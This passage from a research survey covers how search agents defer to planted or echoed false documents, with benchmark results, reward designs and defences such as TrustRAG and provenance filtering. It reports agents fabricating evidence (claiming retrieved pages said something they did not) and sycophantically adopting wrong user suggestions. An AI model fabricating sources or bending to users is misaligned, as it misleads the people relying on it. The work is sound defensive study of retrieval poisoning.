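With this reward, the agent that had seen demonstrations declined 19.2% of questions. It was right on 66.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 55.9% when there was no reward for abstaining. Its share of right answers over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, a smaller drop than with a fixed reward of 0.2, which had reduced that share to 48.8%.

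The basic reward depends on how hard the question was for the model beforehand, not on what the agent has just read. That may be a weakness when evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent with evidence deleted and found that it never explicitly abstained. The test allowed only four searches, which handicapped the agent somewhat because it had trained with up to 20 turns. On one of the two test sets, it tried to search a fifth time in about 60% of attempts. But when allowed eight searches, it still abstained on just 0.5% of questions.

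Agents that refuse less often can partly make up for it by searching more. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, compared four reinforcement-trained agents with their base model on ordinary question sets. According to a language model's labels, the base model answered without finding clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of attempts, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. This is consistent with the findings on abstention, since an agent that finds evidence more often has less reason to abstain. However, retrieved text supported the trained agents' reasoning steps less often than the base model's when the base model had a few worked examples in its prompt.

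### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

If agents follow echoes because clean training never separates repetition from evidence, training that does separate them should help. Yang and colleagues built altered versions of the corpus, each with a known correct response. Some add copies of the primary passage, echoes of the true claim or echoes of the false claim, and the right answer stays the same. Another changes the answer given in the primary passage, and the new answer becomes the right one. The last deletes the evidence, so the agent should abstain. True and false echoes are worded identically except for the answer, so an agent can't succeed by always trusting repeated claims, always rejecting them or recognising their style.

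The method has two stages. The first, called a verification warm-start, uses demonstrations to teach the agent to search past repeated claims. A 32-billion-parameter model receives a note listing the articles that lead to the answer, then tries to answer the question using the search tool. The researchers keep an attempt only if it ends correctly, never mentions the note, and searches only for articles already named in the question or an earlier result. They then remove the note from the prompt and train the smaller agent on the remaining 3,582 demonstrations. The larger model needs the note because it also deferred on 63% of questions without one.

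The second stage is reinforcement learning with this reward:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer after retrieving the primary passage | +1 |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | +1 |
| Gives the right answer without retrieving the primary passage | +0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −λ |

There is also a small bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever the agent then answers. Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary passage and its answer has probability p of being right. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if

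p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers set λ to 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the passage, a right answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1 / 0.35, or about 29%.

These thresholds assume that the evidence exists, which the agent can't know during training. Suppose it hasn't found the passage and there is a 10% chance that the passage has been deleted. Abstaining then has an expected reward of 0.1, and answering is better only if p is above 57%. Much of the incentive to abstain must therefore come from the deleted-evidence questions and not from λ. Consistent with this, training without the demonstrations produced 31.3% abstention on deleted evidence even with λ at zero, and 44.9% with λ at 0.2.

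Standard GRPO would remove even the influence λ does have. If one of four attempts abstains and the other three are wrong, the rewards with λ at 0.1 are 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.043. The abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as in the earlier example with a fixed reward of 0.05. If λ were 10, the rewards and their standard deviation would be a hundred times larger, so the advantages would be the same.

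If rewards were divided by their standard deviation, a single right answer among three wrong ones would get +1.73, the same as a single abstention among three wrong answers. Without the division, the right answer gets 0.825 and the abstention 0.075, which is 11 times smaller. The researchers therefore subtract the mean but don't divide. When they did divide, with λ at 0.1, agents abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

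Hard questions worsen the problem because they produce most of the failed groups and the division gives them extra weight. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A small improvement on a question the agent gets right 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

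### What the retraining achieved

Both stages turned out to be necessary. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Right answers, eight echoes | Abstention, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact-match reward | 35.2% | 67.7% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| New reward, no demonstrations | 45.4% | 69.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
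| Demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Demonstrations, then new reward | 14.3% | 28.9% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The full method also brought the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model to about 30% deference at eight echoes. The 7-billion-parameter agent kept its gains without further training when the researchers replaced the search engine with two others.

In the third row, training on corpora with misleading echoes and a carefully designed reward did not help by itself, presumably because the agent so rarely searched past the echoes that there was little good behaviour to reinforce. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own demonstrations, deference at eight echoes was 51.5%.

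The details of the reward seem to matter less. Deference was between 29% and 31% after the researchers removed each of the penalty for wrong answers, the lower reward for unsupported answers and the retrieval bonus. Abstention fell to 20.6% without the penalty. The researchers removed these parts one at a time, so it's still unclear whether a plain exact-match reward would have worked on the same altered corpora after the same demonstrations.

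The 28.9% average also combines very different results from the two test sets. The agent deferred on 19.0% of questions in the set whose echoes came from the same model that wrote the training echoes. In the other set, where a different model wrote the echoes, it deferred on 38.8%, down from 60.5% before training. The 38.8% figure is probably the better guide to how often the agent would defer to unfamiliar echoes.

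When the retrained agent reached the primary passage, it deferred on 5.6% of questions in one set and 13.0% in the other, compared with 30.8% for the base model across both sets. So the method seems to have improved how the agent weighs evidence as well as how it searches.

### Filtering the results instead

Filtering an agent's search results takes fewer resources than retraining the agent. TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and discards those that look planted, reduced the base model's deference at eight echoes to 22.8%, lower than retraining did. But with the filter, the model answered only 9.4% of questions correctly. On the Hearst question, the filter removed the echoes and left nothing about when Hearst entered publishing, and the agent abstained instead of searching again.

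TrustRAG was also less effective when there were fewer echoes: deference was 35.4% with one echo and 41.7% with three. When the researchers added three accurate copies of the primary passage, TrustRAG reduced accuracy, apparently by discarding good evidence.

Other defences did worse. Warning the model in its prompt, removing near-duplicates, and grouping pages with a shared writing template all left deference at about 59–63%. The last two had little to detect because the echoes were worded differently and shared no template. MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved passages, reduced deference to 48.4% but abstained on 76% of questions even when no echoes were present.

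Filtering and retraining work well together. Adding TrustRAG reduced the retrained agent's deference to 12.8% and raised its correct answers to 19.0%. A filter that removed passages with similar meanings gave slightly more correct answers, 20.2%, but left deference almost unchanged.

Even these agents answer only about one question in five correctly when there are eight echoes. The task is hard for such small models, and the retrained agent got only 27.3% right on the clean corpus. Its caution also lowers its accuracy on seven standard question sets, where it answered 34.9% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, though 47.1% of the answers it gave were right. It is still poor at judging when to abstain, declining 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available.

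The researchers trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and the agents searched only Wikipedia. The live web adds changing rankings, pages written to attract search traffic, and compromised sites. Agents there can also see who published a page and often when, which might help them recognise when a page is repeating another's claim, or might make a false claim look more convincing.

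## Do stronger agents check a plain false statement against the records?

The agents in *EchoSpec* were small and could search only four times per question. *DRNOISE*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests large commercial models, gives them up to 100 search steps and plants only one false page per question. The models still followed that page most of the time, although the test makes the false answer much easier to reach than the true one.

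### One false page among the records

Each of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* has two chains of invented business records, such as ledgers, rosters and compliance logs. Either chain implies the right answer, but no single record states it. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made all three of its deliveries that month on time. To answer from the first chain, an agent has to look up the suppliers' codes in a vendor directory (V-73 is Brindle Components and V-18 is Orison Fabrication), check when each certification expires, and compare scheduled and actual arrival times. The second chain uses payment account numbers and gate records, and leads to the same answer, Brindle Components.

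The researchers ran each agent on a "clean" collection of documents, which contains both chains and a large amount of background material, and on a "noisy" one that adds a single page. In this task, the added page is a trade publication's supplier review, which names Orison Fabrication. The review answers the question in one sentence, using almost the same words as the question, but the records contradict it. Because the companies are invented, an agent can't know the answer from memory. This avoids a problem that *DeepStress* (2026) raises about such tests, which is that an agent that answers correctly despite false pages may have seen the test questions in training.

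| Model | Right answers, clean | Right answers, noisy | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

These figures are averages over three runs. Qwen's deference figure covers only about 13 tasks per run, too few to tell us much. Among the other four models, scores on the clean collection poorly predicted resistance to the false page. MiMo and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same clean score but quite different deference. In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 87 tasks, the right answer on 12 and some other answer on one. The 87 included all 19 tasks it had got wrong without the false page.

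GPT-5.4's score on the same tasks also fell in a different agent program, MiroFlow, from 70% to 22% in a single run. Switching to keyword search didn't help either. GPT-5.4 got only 23 clean tasks right, and it got all 23 wrong when the false page was present.

Deference is higher here than the 29–48% that a single echo produced in *EchoSpec*, where one passage states the right answer outright. When *DRNOISE* replaced one chain of records with a report that also stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's score on the noisy collection rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, and its deference fell from 84.0% to 35.8%, about the level of the small models. The higher deference therefore doesn't mean that the larger models are more easily misled.

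### What GPT-5.4 read and what it used

GPT-5.4 can do the reasoning that these tasks require. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, so that it didn't need to search, it answered every task correctly without the false page and 91 of them with it. It therefore solved at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which the false page had overturned its answer when it had to search.

The false page made GPT-5.4 search less. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks on which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16. An agent doesn't always need a complete chain, since GPT-5.4 got 81 clean tasks right with only 45 complete chains, perhaps by combining parts of the two chains. In every noisy attempt, it retrieved at least one truthful record along with the false page, so it had a record to start checking from.

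The researchers also read three failed attempts closely. They chose the three to illustrate different problems, so we can't infer from them how common each problem is. In the first, the agent stopped after two searches, although the records it had retrieved were compatible with both the right answer and the false one. In the second, the question asked for a branch whose battery storage was online in June. The agent retrieved a record listing the Brookmere branch's battery as under maintenance, but still answered "Brookmere".

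The third case is the hardest to explain by early stopping. The agent searched nine times, compared with five on the clean collection. By the seventh search it had records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that Rook Machining, the false answer, had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but the agent still answered "Rook Machining".

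Instructions can change this behaviour substantially. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its answer against the evidence and keep searching raised its noisy score from 12 to 28. The score rose to 67 when the instructions warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to rely on the underlying records if the two conflicted. Requiring at least two record-level documents had about the same effect (64). Both of the stronger instructions describe the planted page fairly closely, and a developer who didn't know what kind of false page to expect might not think to write them. Still, the same model with the same search tool gave more than five times as many right answers under these instructions, so much of the failure comes from GPT-5.4's default behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

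The apparent source of the claim mattered less. When an anonymous forum post made the false claim in hedged language, deference fell from 84.0% to 54.3%. Presenting the claim as an official audit report left deference at 82.7%, about the same as with the trade review.

### How small chances of stopping add up

*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of how an agent with a perfect clean score could still fail. Suppose that it takes m steps to refute the false page. For Orison Fabrication these might be finding its code, the shipments under that code, their scheduled times and their actual arrivals. Once the agent has seen the false page, it has a probability s of stopping at each step and giving the false answer. If it completes every step, it answers correctly. The chance of completing them all is (1 − s)^m, so

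probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 0.2 and m is 4, the agent is wrong with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, even though it continues four times out of five at each step. With eight steps, the probability rises to 83%. With four steps and s at 0.05, it falls to 19%.

A higher limit on searches makes no difference in this model, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. GPT-5.4 likewise stopped after an average of 4.5 searches, though it could have made many more.

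Real searches also fail sometimes. If each one succeeds in advancing the check with probability p, then even with unlimited searches the chance of completing the check can be as low as

[(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

With p at 0.5 and the earlier values of s and m, this is (0.4 / 0.6)⁴, or about 20%, so the chance of the false answer is about 80%. An agent may also ignore a refutation it has found, as in the Rook Machining case. If it does so one time in ten, the original 59% chance of the false answer rises to 63%.

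The researchers didn't measure s, p or m for any of the agents, so the formulas show what is possible but don't explain the scores in the table. The formulas do suggest that changing when an agent stops matters more than letting it search longer.

*DRNOISE* can't show whether outcome reward causes a high s, because it compares finished models and includes no version of the same model from before reinforcement learning. Outcome reward could be the cause, since training on questions where the first stated answer is usually right gives an agent little reason to keep searching. But the habit could equally come from example trajectories, other training or the pretraining text. The base models in *EchoSpec* also stopped early when they met echoes. GPT-5.4's developer could help separate these causes by using the same pairs of collections to test copies of the model saved before and after search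 training.

The scores are also a poor estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Every noisy task includes a false page that closely matches the question, and working out the truth always takes several steps. On the real web, many true answers are stated plainly, and a trade journalist may well have read the records. Believing the review is risky but not absurd when the agent has seen nothing that contradicts it, and is harder to defend after the agent has read that the shipment was late.

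### False documents in long research reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that wrote full reports and could draw on ordinary web results. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. The documents looked like papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and were attributed to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. The researchers added them to the material available to two open agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three different models.

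With one of these documents, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, compared with none without them. Reports that only mentioned the claim or argued against it didn't count.

Before the test, five models with search tools checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five judged to be misleading. Three of those models then ran the agents in the test. A model could therefore reject a document when asked to check it, but accept the document's conclusion during a longer task. This fits the evidence from *DRNOISE* that agents often can check but don't.

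The timing of the false document also mattered. Agents adopted its conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received it before starting their research, 44.2% when they received it partway through, and 85.5% when they received it just before writing the report. Doing more research after reading a false document seems to give agents a chance to correct themselves, though they often don't.

More capable models weren't consistently safer. Zhu and colleagues ranked their three models by a general capability index. In WebThinker, the highest-ranked model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, adopted the false conclusion most often (60% of reports), while in DeerFlow the lowest-ranked, Intern-S1-Pro, did so most often (76%).

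They also tested Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the false documents as local files. This makes the results hard to compare with the others, because an agent may reasonably trust a file from its user more than a page it finds online. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when given three paper-style documents from institutions of high standing, and in 8% when the institutions were of low standing.

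So Gemini took account of where a document appeared to come from, much more than GPT-5.4 did in *DRNOISE*. But the impressive institutions were also fictional. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness. Models give a claim more weight when it is labeled as coming from a privileged source, even if nothing authenticates the label, so anyone who can write the text can get that extra weight.

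Two defences each reduced adoption in DeerFlow. An instruction to verify evidence lowered it from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, adoption fell as low as 15% for one model but was 62% for Intern-S1-Pro, slightly higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it may have found the false document again and taken it as support.

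### Copies that look like confirmation

The verification instruction calls for independent evidence, but an agent may not be able to tell whether two pages are independent. According to *EchoSpec*, *Evidence Laundering* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that deep research agents treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support for it.

Their defence, a filter called a provenance gate, looks for pages with the same underlying structure, or "writing skeleton", and counts them as one source. It reduced the effect in their tests, but it depends on the copies sharing a recognisable structure, which the echoes in *EchoSpec* lacked.

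A shared structure suggests a shared origin but doesn't prove it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) applies the stricter test of separate evidence roots, and also requires each piece of evidence to have at least one acceptable root. A page therefore can't corroborate anything if nobody can trace its origin, which is true of much of the web.

A gentler approach is to count related reports for less. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a rule, from work by Wu, that gives each of m reports with a common origin the weight

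1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where ρ reflects how strongly the reports depend on one another. If ρ is 1, eight reports together count as one. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 1.8, and if it is 0, they count as eight. To use the rule, an agent still has to know which reports belong together.

Language models seem to recognise some copies without help. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most of the models it tested strongly discount exact repetitions. But *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that models judging news stories, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, treat copies of a report as confirmation. Both results could hold if the news copies were worded differently and the models noticed repeated wording but not a shared origin.

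When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to answer "Unsure", it did so when given a single report, but copies of that report moved it to "True". A note saying that the reports shared a source helped only when it was correct, and a mistaken note led the model to reject true news as well. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, ignored the note. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* recommends looking for the signs of a shared source that journalists use, such as agency credits, common ownership, publication times, and shared errors or quotations.

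Extra copies of a false document add less when an agent already accepts the first one. In the open agent programs that Zhu and colleagues tested, going from one false document to five raised the average adoption rate only from 54.7% to 58.3%. Gemini Deep Research adopted the conclusion of a single false document less often, in 27% of reports, but the rate doubled to 54% with three. Recognising copies may matter much more for an agent that waits for a second source.

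### Tests of live products in autumn 2026

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and later tests show large differences between models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, November 2026) describes 6,156 shopping runs by nine models. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did. Current models therefore don't inevitably fall for false offers, though rejecting an obvious fake is easier than piecing together shipping records to refute a plausible review.

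Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that live AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other planted topics did not catch on. An invented concept is especially easy to plant because no earlier pages contradict it.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as ones impersonating real retailers, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it. The rates at which the chatbots showed risky sites are much lower than the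 deference rates in *DRNOISE*, but they cover all answers, including those for which the search may have returned no risky site.

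## Do agents favour sources that confirm an answer they already expect?

The agents in the last two sections came across a false claim while searching. An agent can also start with an answer in mind and look for pages that agree with it, which psychologists call confirmation bias when people do it.

The expected answer can come from the agent's training, the user's suggestion, or the grader's gold answer. In the bridge example, the agent might already associate the Harrow Point Bridge with 1932, the user might write "I think it opened in 1932", and the gold answer might be 1932. The agent can act on the first two, but it never sees the gold answer, so it can't look for pages that match it. It can only learn, over many training questions, which habits tend to produce a match. The exact-match training in *EchoSpec* works this way, and the habits it builds depend on the source of the gold answers,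 which is often an encyclopedia that other pages copy.

The main evidence about answers suggested by users comes from a controlled experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). Two other works study answers that agents remember. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether agents search or merely verify what they remember, and *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to keep memory and retrieved text separate.

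### A wrong suggestion from the user

Xiao and Yu built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents, and gave ten models tools to search the documents by keyword and open them. A program wrote the documents, so the researchers knew which answer each one supported. They could record separately what appeared in the search results, what the agent opened and what it answered.

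In one question, the agent has to find out who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Firsthand records from the time support the right author, Dagny Vantiel, while an equal number of later records name Maren Corvane. Each agent tried the question as written, then with an added line in which the user said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agents could make up to eight tool calls. The table shows the drop caused by the wrong suggestion, in percentage points, over about 200 such worlds. "Right evidence" means at least one document that supports the right author.

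| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in right evidence found | Fall in right evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
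| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The last three models did slightly better with the wrong suggestion, but those differences could be due to chance. The researchers left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

Luna and Sol went wrong mainly in their queries. The suggestion raised the share of Luna's queries that contained the wrong author's name from 14% to 79%. The search tool matches words, so those queries mostly returned documents about Corvane. Xiao and Yu could not separate a preference for confirming pages from the effect of repeating a word, and the suggestion might do less damage with a search engine that matches meaning. Searching for the name is also a sensible first step when the user has asked the agent to check it. It becomes a problem if the agent never goes on to search without the name, since Luna found the right evidence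 in 76% of the worlds when it had no name to repeat.

Qwen3-Next's search results usually included the right evidence, but it opened that evidence less often. MiniMax opened the evidence in most trials but named the wrong author in 45% of those trials, compared with 23% without the suggestion.

Correct suggestions helped, by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. If a share q of users' suggestions are right, Luna's responsiveness raises its accuracy overall when

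30.5q > 43.5(1 − q), which means q > 59%

Users who volunteer an answer may well be right more often than that. A developer who trained on such conversations and rewarded correct answers could therefore reinforce Luna's habit, even though the habit fails the users who most need their answers checked.

The habit may be confirmation bias, but the results fit equally well with ordinary trust in the user or with sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models shift towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. When a source described as reliable contradicts the user, the models more often side with the source. This looks more like giving too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts than like trying to please the user. The two may also be hard to separate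 in training. In the same study, removing a small set of weights that support sycophancy also made the models respond less to corrections from reliable sources.

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, again with the wrong suggestion present. The first, to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis, raised Luna's accuracy by 30.0 points and Sol's by 40.0, and both opened evidence for the right answer far more often. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points while opening hardly any more of that evidence. Opening more of it did not guarantee better answers, since MiniMax opened it 7.0 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. The second instruction, to open a source for each candidate answer seen so far, helped Luna and Sol only about half as much, presumably because it does nothing for an agent that has seen only one candidate.

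### The order of the search results

An agent that starts with no expected answer can form one from the first search result. To test this, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one supporting neither, then swapped the order of the wrong and right documents. In the nine models where they detected an effect, putting the wrong document first raised the rate at which agents adopted its answer by 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66.0 points (MiniMax).

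Opus 5, which the user's suggestion hadn't affected, was 26.0 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the wrong document came first. In that order, it opened the right document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58, but did in 43% of the other 142. An agent that checks its user's suggestions may still trust the top search result.

Agents in this test could make only three tool calls. An agent that searched once and opened two documents would have one supporting each answer and little reason to choose between them. Declining to choose is a fair response, and GLM-5 declined in 89% of trials and Sonnet 4.6 in 67%. So the experiment mostly measures how agents break a near-tie. When the models received all five relevant documents in full, without having to search, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. But three of those documents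 supported the right answer and two the wrong one, so this version removed the near-tie as well as the need to search.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using real studies from systematic reviews. They scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side of a question it supported, and had two open models search for four rounds. Listing the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the agent read by 0.24. Some of that change occurs because agents open whatever is at the top. The researchers worry more that early findings also shape later queries and the decision to stop, so that an agent can summarise its reading faithfully and still give a one-sided report.

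### How agents test their own guesses

In another version of their experiment, Xiao and Yu told agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This had little effect on accuracy, and the only change they detected was an improvement in GLM-5. However, the agents were guessing about invented people, so they had no knowledge to base a hypothesis on and little reason to keep it.

Agents seem more likely to keep a guess that they formed from evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers and learns whether they obey it too, for up to 45 rounds. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and the model guesses "even numbers going up by two". Proposing 8, 10, 12 is a compatible test because it fits the guess, while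 proposing 1, 5, 20 is an incompatible test. If the hidden rule is just "increasing numbers", every compatible test gets a yes without revealing that the guess is wrong. The incompatible test also gets a yes, which refutes the guess.

The researchers measured confirmation bias as

incompatible tests / compatible tests

with lower values meaning more bias. The ratio was between 0.14 and 0.72 across eleven model set-ups, so every one of them made mostly compatible tests. Set-ups with higher ratios tended to find more rules. Reasoning at length before answering didn't raise the ratio. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised success from 33% to 41%, but the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

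Prompts that made models consider opposites raised average success from 42% to 56% in the six set-ups that reason at length. Results for the others were mixed. Training also helped. A model that learned from its own attempts under such a prompt did better even without the prompt, and some of the gain carried over to a different puzzle.

Compatible tests aren't always a sign of bias. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that such a test can refute a guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess. The hidden rules in this study were mostly broad, which made compatible tests less useful than they might be elsewhere. In a web search, a query that includes the guessed answer is a little like a compatible test. It can find no support for the guess, but if even one mistaken page supports it, the query will probably find that page.

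In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure this tendency directly in actual web searches, as the share of attempts in which at least half of the queries pursue a single wrong candidate. They ran OpenAI's o3 model in four agent programs on 300 BrowseComp questions, and a language model that was given the right answers labelled the queries. In one attempt, the clues described someone who was promoted from a coordinator job, had a child born in the United States and released a first single between 2010 and 2015. The answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent was looking for a Filipina actress in its first query and was still doing so in its 49th.

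Fixation on one wrong candidate is a problem in long searches, but not the main one. It occurred in 6.7% to 9.7% of attempts, depending on the program. The program with the highest rate also answered the most questions correctly (56%). Even if all its fixated attempts failed, they would account for only about 22% of its failures. Overly generic searching was much more common, occurring in 34% of the same program's attempts.

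Agents can also persist with an unproductive line of search because of earlier steps in their record. Xiao and Yu inserted ten earlier search steps that led to a dead end. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten neutral steps of the same length. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead-end steps than after the neutral ones, and MiniMax wasn't affected. Describing the earlier work in the prompt as someone else's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference, so the effect doesn't seem to come from agents defending their own choices.

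### Answers from memory

Large models can answer many search-test questions from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts with no search tool. When agents could search, more than half of their queries started from something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. After the four agents in the study retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

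Guessing first can be reasonable, because BrowseComp questions give obscure clues and the only practical approach is often to propose a candidate and check it. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left irrelevant and misleading ones, the average score fell to 6.2%, far below the 26.1% that the same six models achieved from memory alone. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to agents depending on memory, using search to confirm their guesses and coping badly when they find no confirmation. But agents that simply kept their remembered answers would have scored closer to 26.1%. They seem to have dropped right answers because they couldn't find support, or because the misleading documents led them to other answers. So an agent can base its queries on memory and still give retrieved text too much weight when choosing its answer.

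Huang and colleagues measured a different form of dependence on memory, evidence fabrication, in which an agent's reasoning depends on facts that aren't in the information it was given. A language model judged whether this had happened, and it agreed with human checkers in 197 of 200 cases. The fabrication rates were 16.0% for Search-R1, 13.4% for IKEA and 11.1% for AutoRefine, three earlier designs for search agents trained with reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues use "source" to mean either the model's memory or the retrieved text, not a website, so their results don't show which publishers an agent trusts.

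When asked where the Louisiana Purchase was signed in 1803, Search-R1 retrieved three documents, none of which mentioned Paris. It then wrote that it knew from the search results that the place was Paris. Paris is correct, so the answer would receive the full outcome reward. Fabrication like this occurred in 7.6% of Search-R1's right answers and 24.1% of its wrong ones.

SOAR separates the two streams. Whenever the agent searches, the same model also lists what it remembers about the query, without seeing the rest of the attempt. The agent receives both lists, labelled "internal" and "external", and must declare which one it is using before it answers. The reward is

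R = correct answer + 0.2 · valid format + 0.1 · source consistency

where each term is 1 or 0, and source consistency is 1 if the answer matches the text of the declared stream. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, fabrication fell to about 4%, and average accuracy over seven test sets was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1.

The source-consistency term rewards an agent for labelling its source accurately, whether or not it prefers better evidence. An agent that recalls "Paris" and labels the source "internal" earns the reward. The comparison of fabrication rates also has a problem. The judge is told to check whether the reasoning depends on facts in the agent's information block, and in SOAR that block includes remembered facts. If the judge saw the whole block, using memory would no longer count as fabrication. Separating the streams lowered the rate from 16.1% to 6.8% before the new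 reward was added, but some of that drop may come from this change in what counts as fabrication. The further drop to 4.1% is better evidence, because both agents in that comparison had the same kind of block.

Huang and colleagues also corrupted 5% of the training questions. They chose obscure questions that the model could answer from memory and replaced the correct retrieved text with misleading text, so that an agent earned the reward by ignoring the retrieved text. Fabrication rose from 16.1% to 18.2% in Search-R1, from 13.2% to 15.0% in IKEA and by 1.5 points in AutoRefine, but by only 0.3 points in SOAR. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, the three older designs lost 3.3 to 3.9 points of accuracy and SOAR lost 1.9.

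Changes of about two points are small, and repeating the training might shift them. Still, this was a controlled change to what earned the outcome reward, and it moved the older agents' reliance on memory in the expected direction. These agents appear to have learned to distrust retrieved text in general, which hurt their performance on questions where the text was fine.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, argue that outcome rewards encourage agents to settle on an answer from memory and retrieve pages only to confirm it. They propose measuring how much retrieved text influences the agent's next step:

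(1/m) · [log P(next step | text visible) − log P(next step | text hidden)]

Here m is the number of tokens in the step. A value near zero means the agent would probably have written the same thing without reading the text. A high value can't fully separate an agent that changed its mind from one that found the agreement it was looking for, because a step like "This confirms that it was Paris" also becomes more likely once a page has mentioned Paris.

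### Can outcome reward strengthen an expectation?

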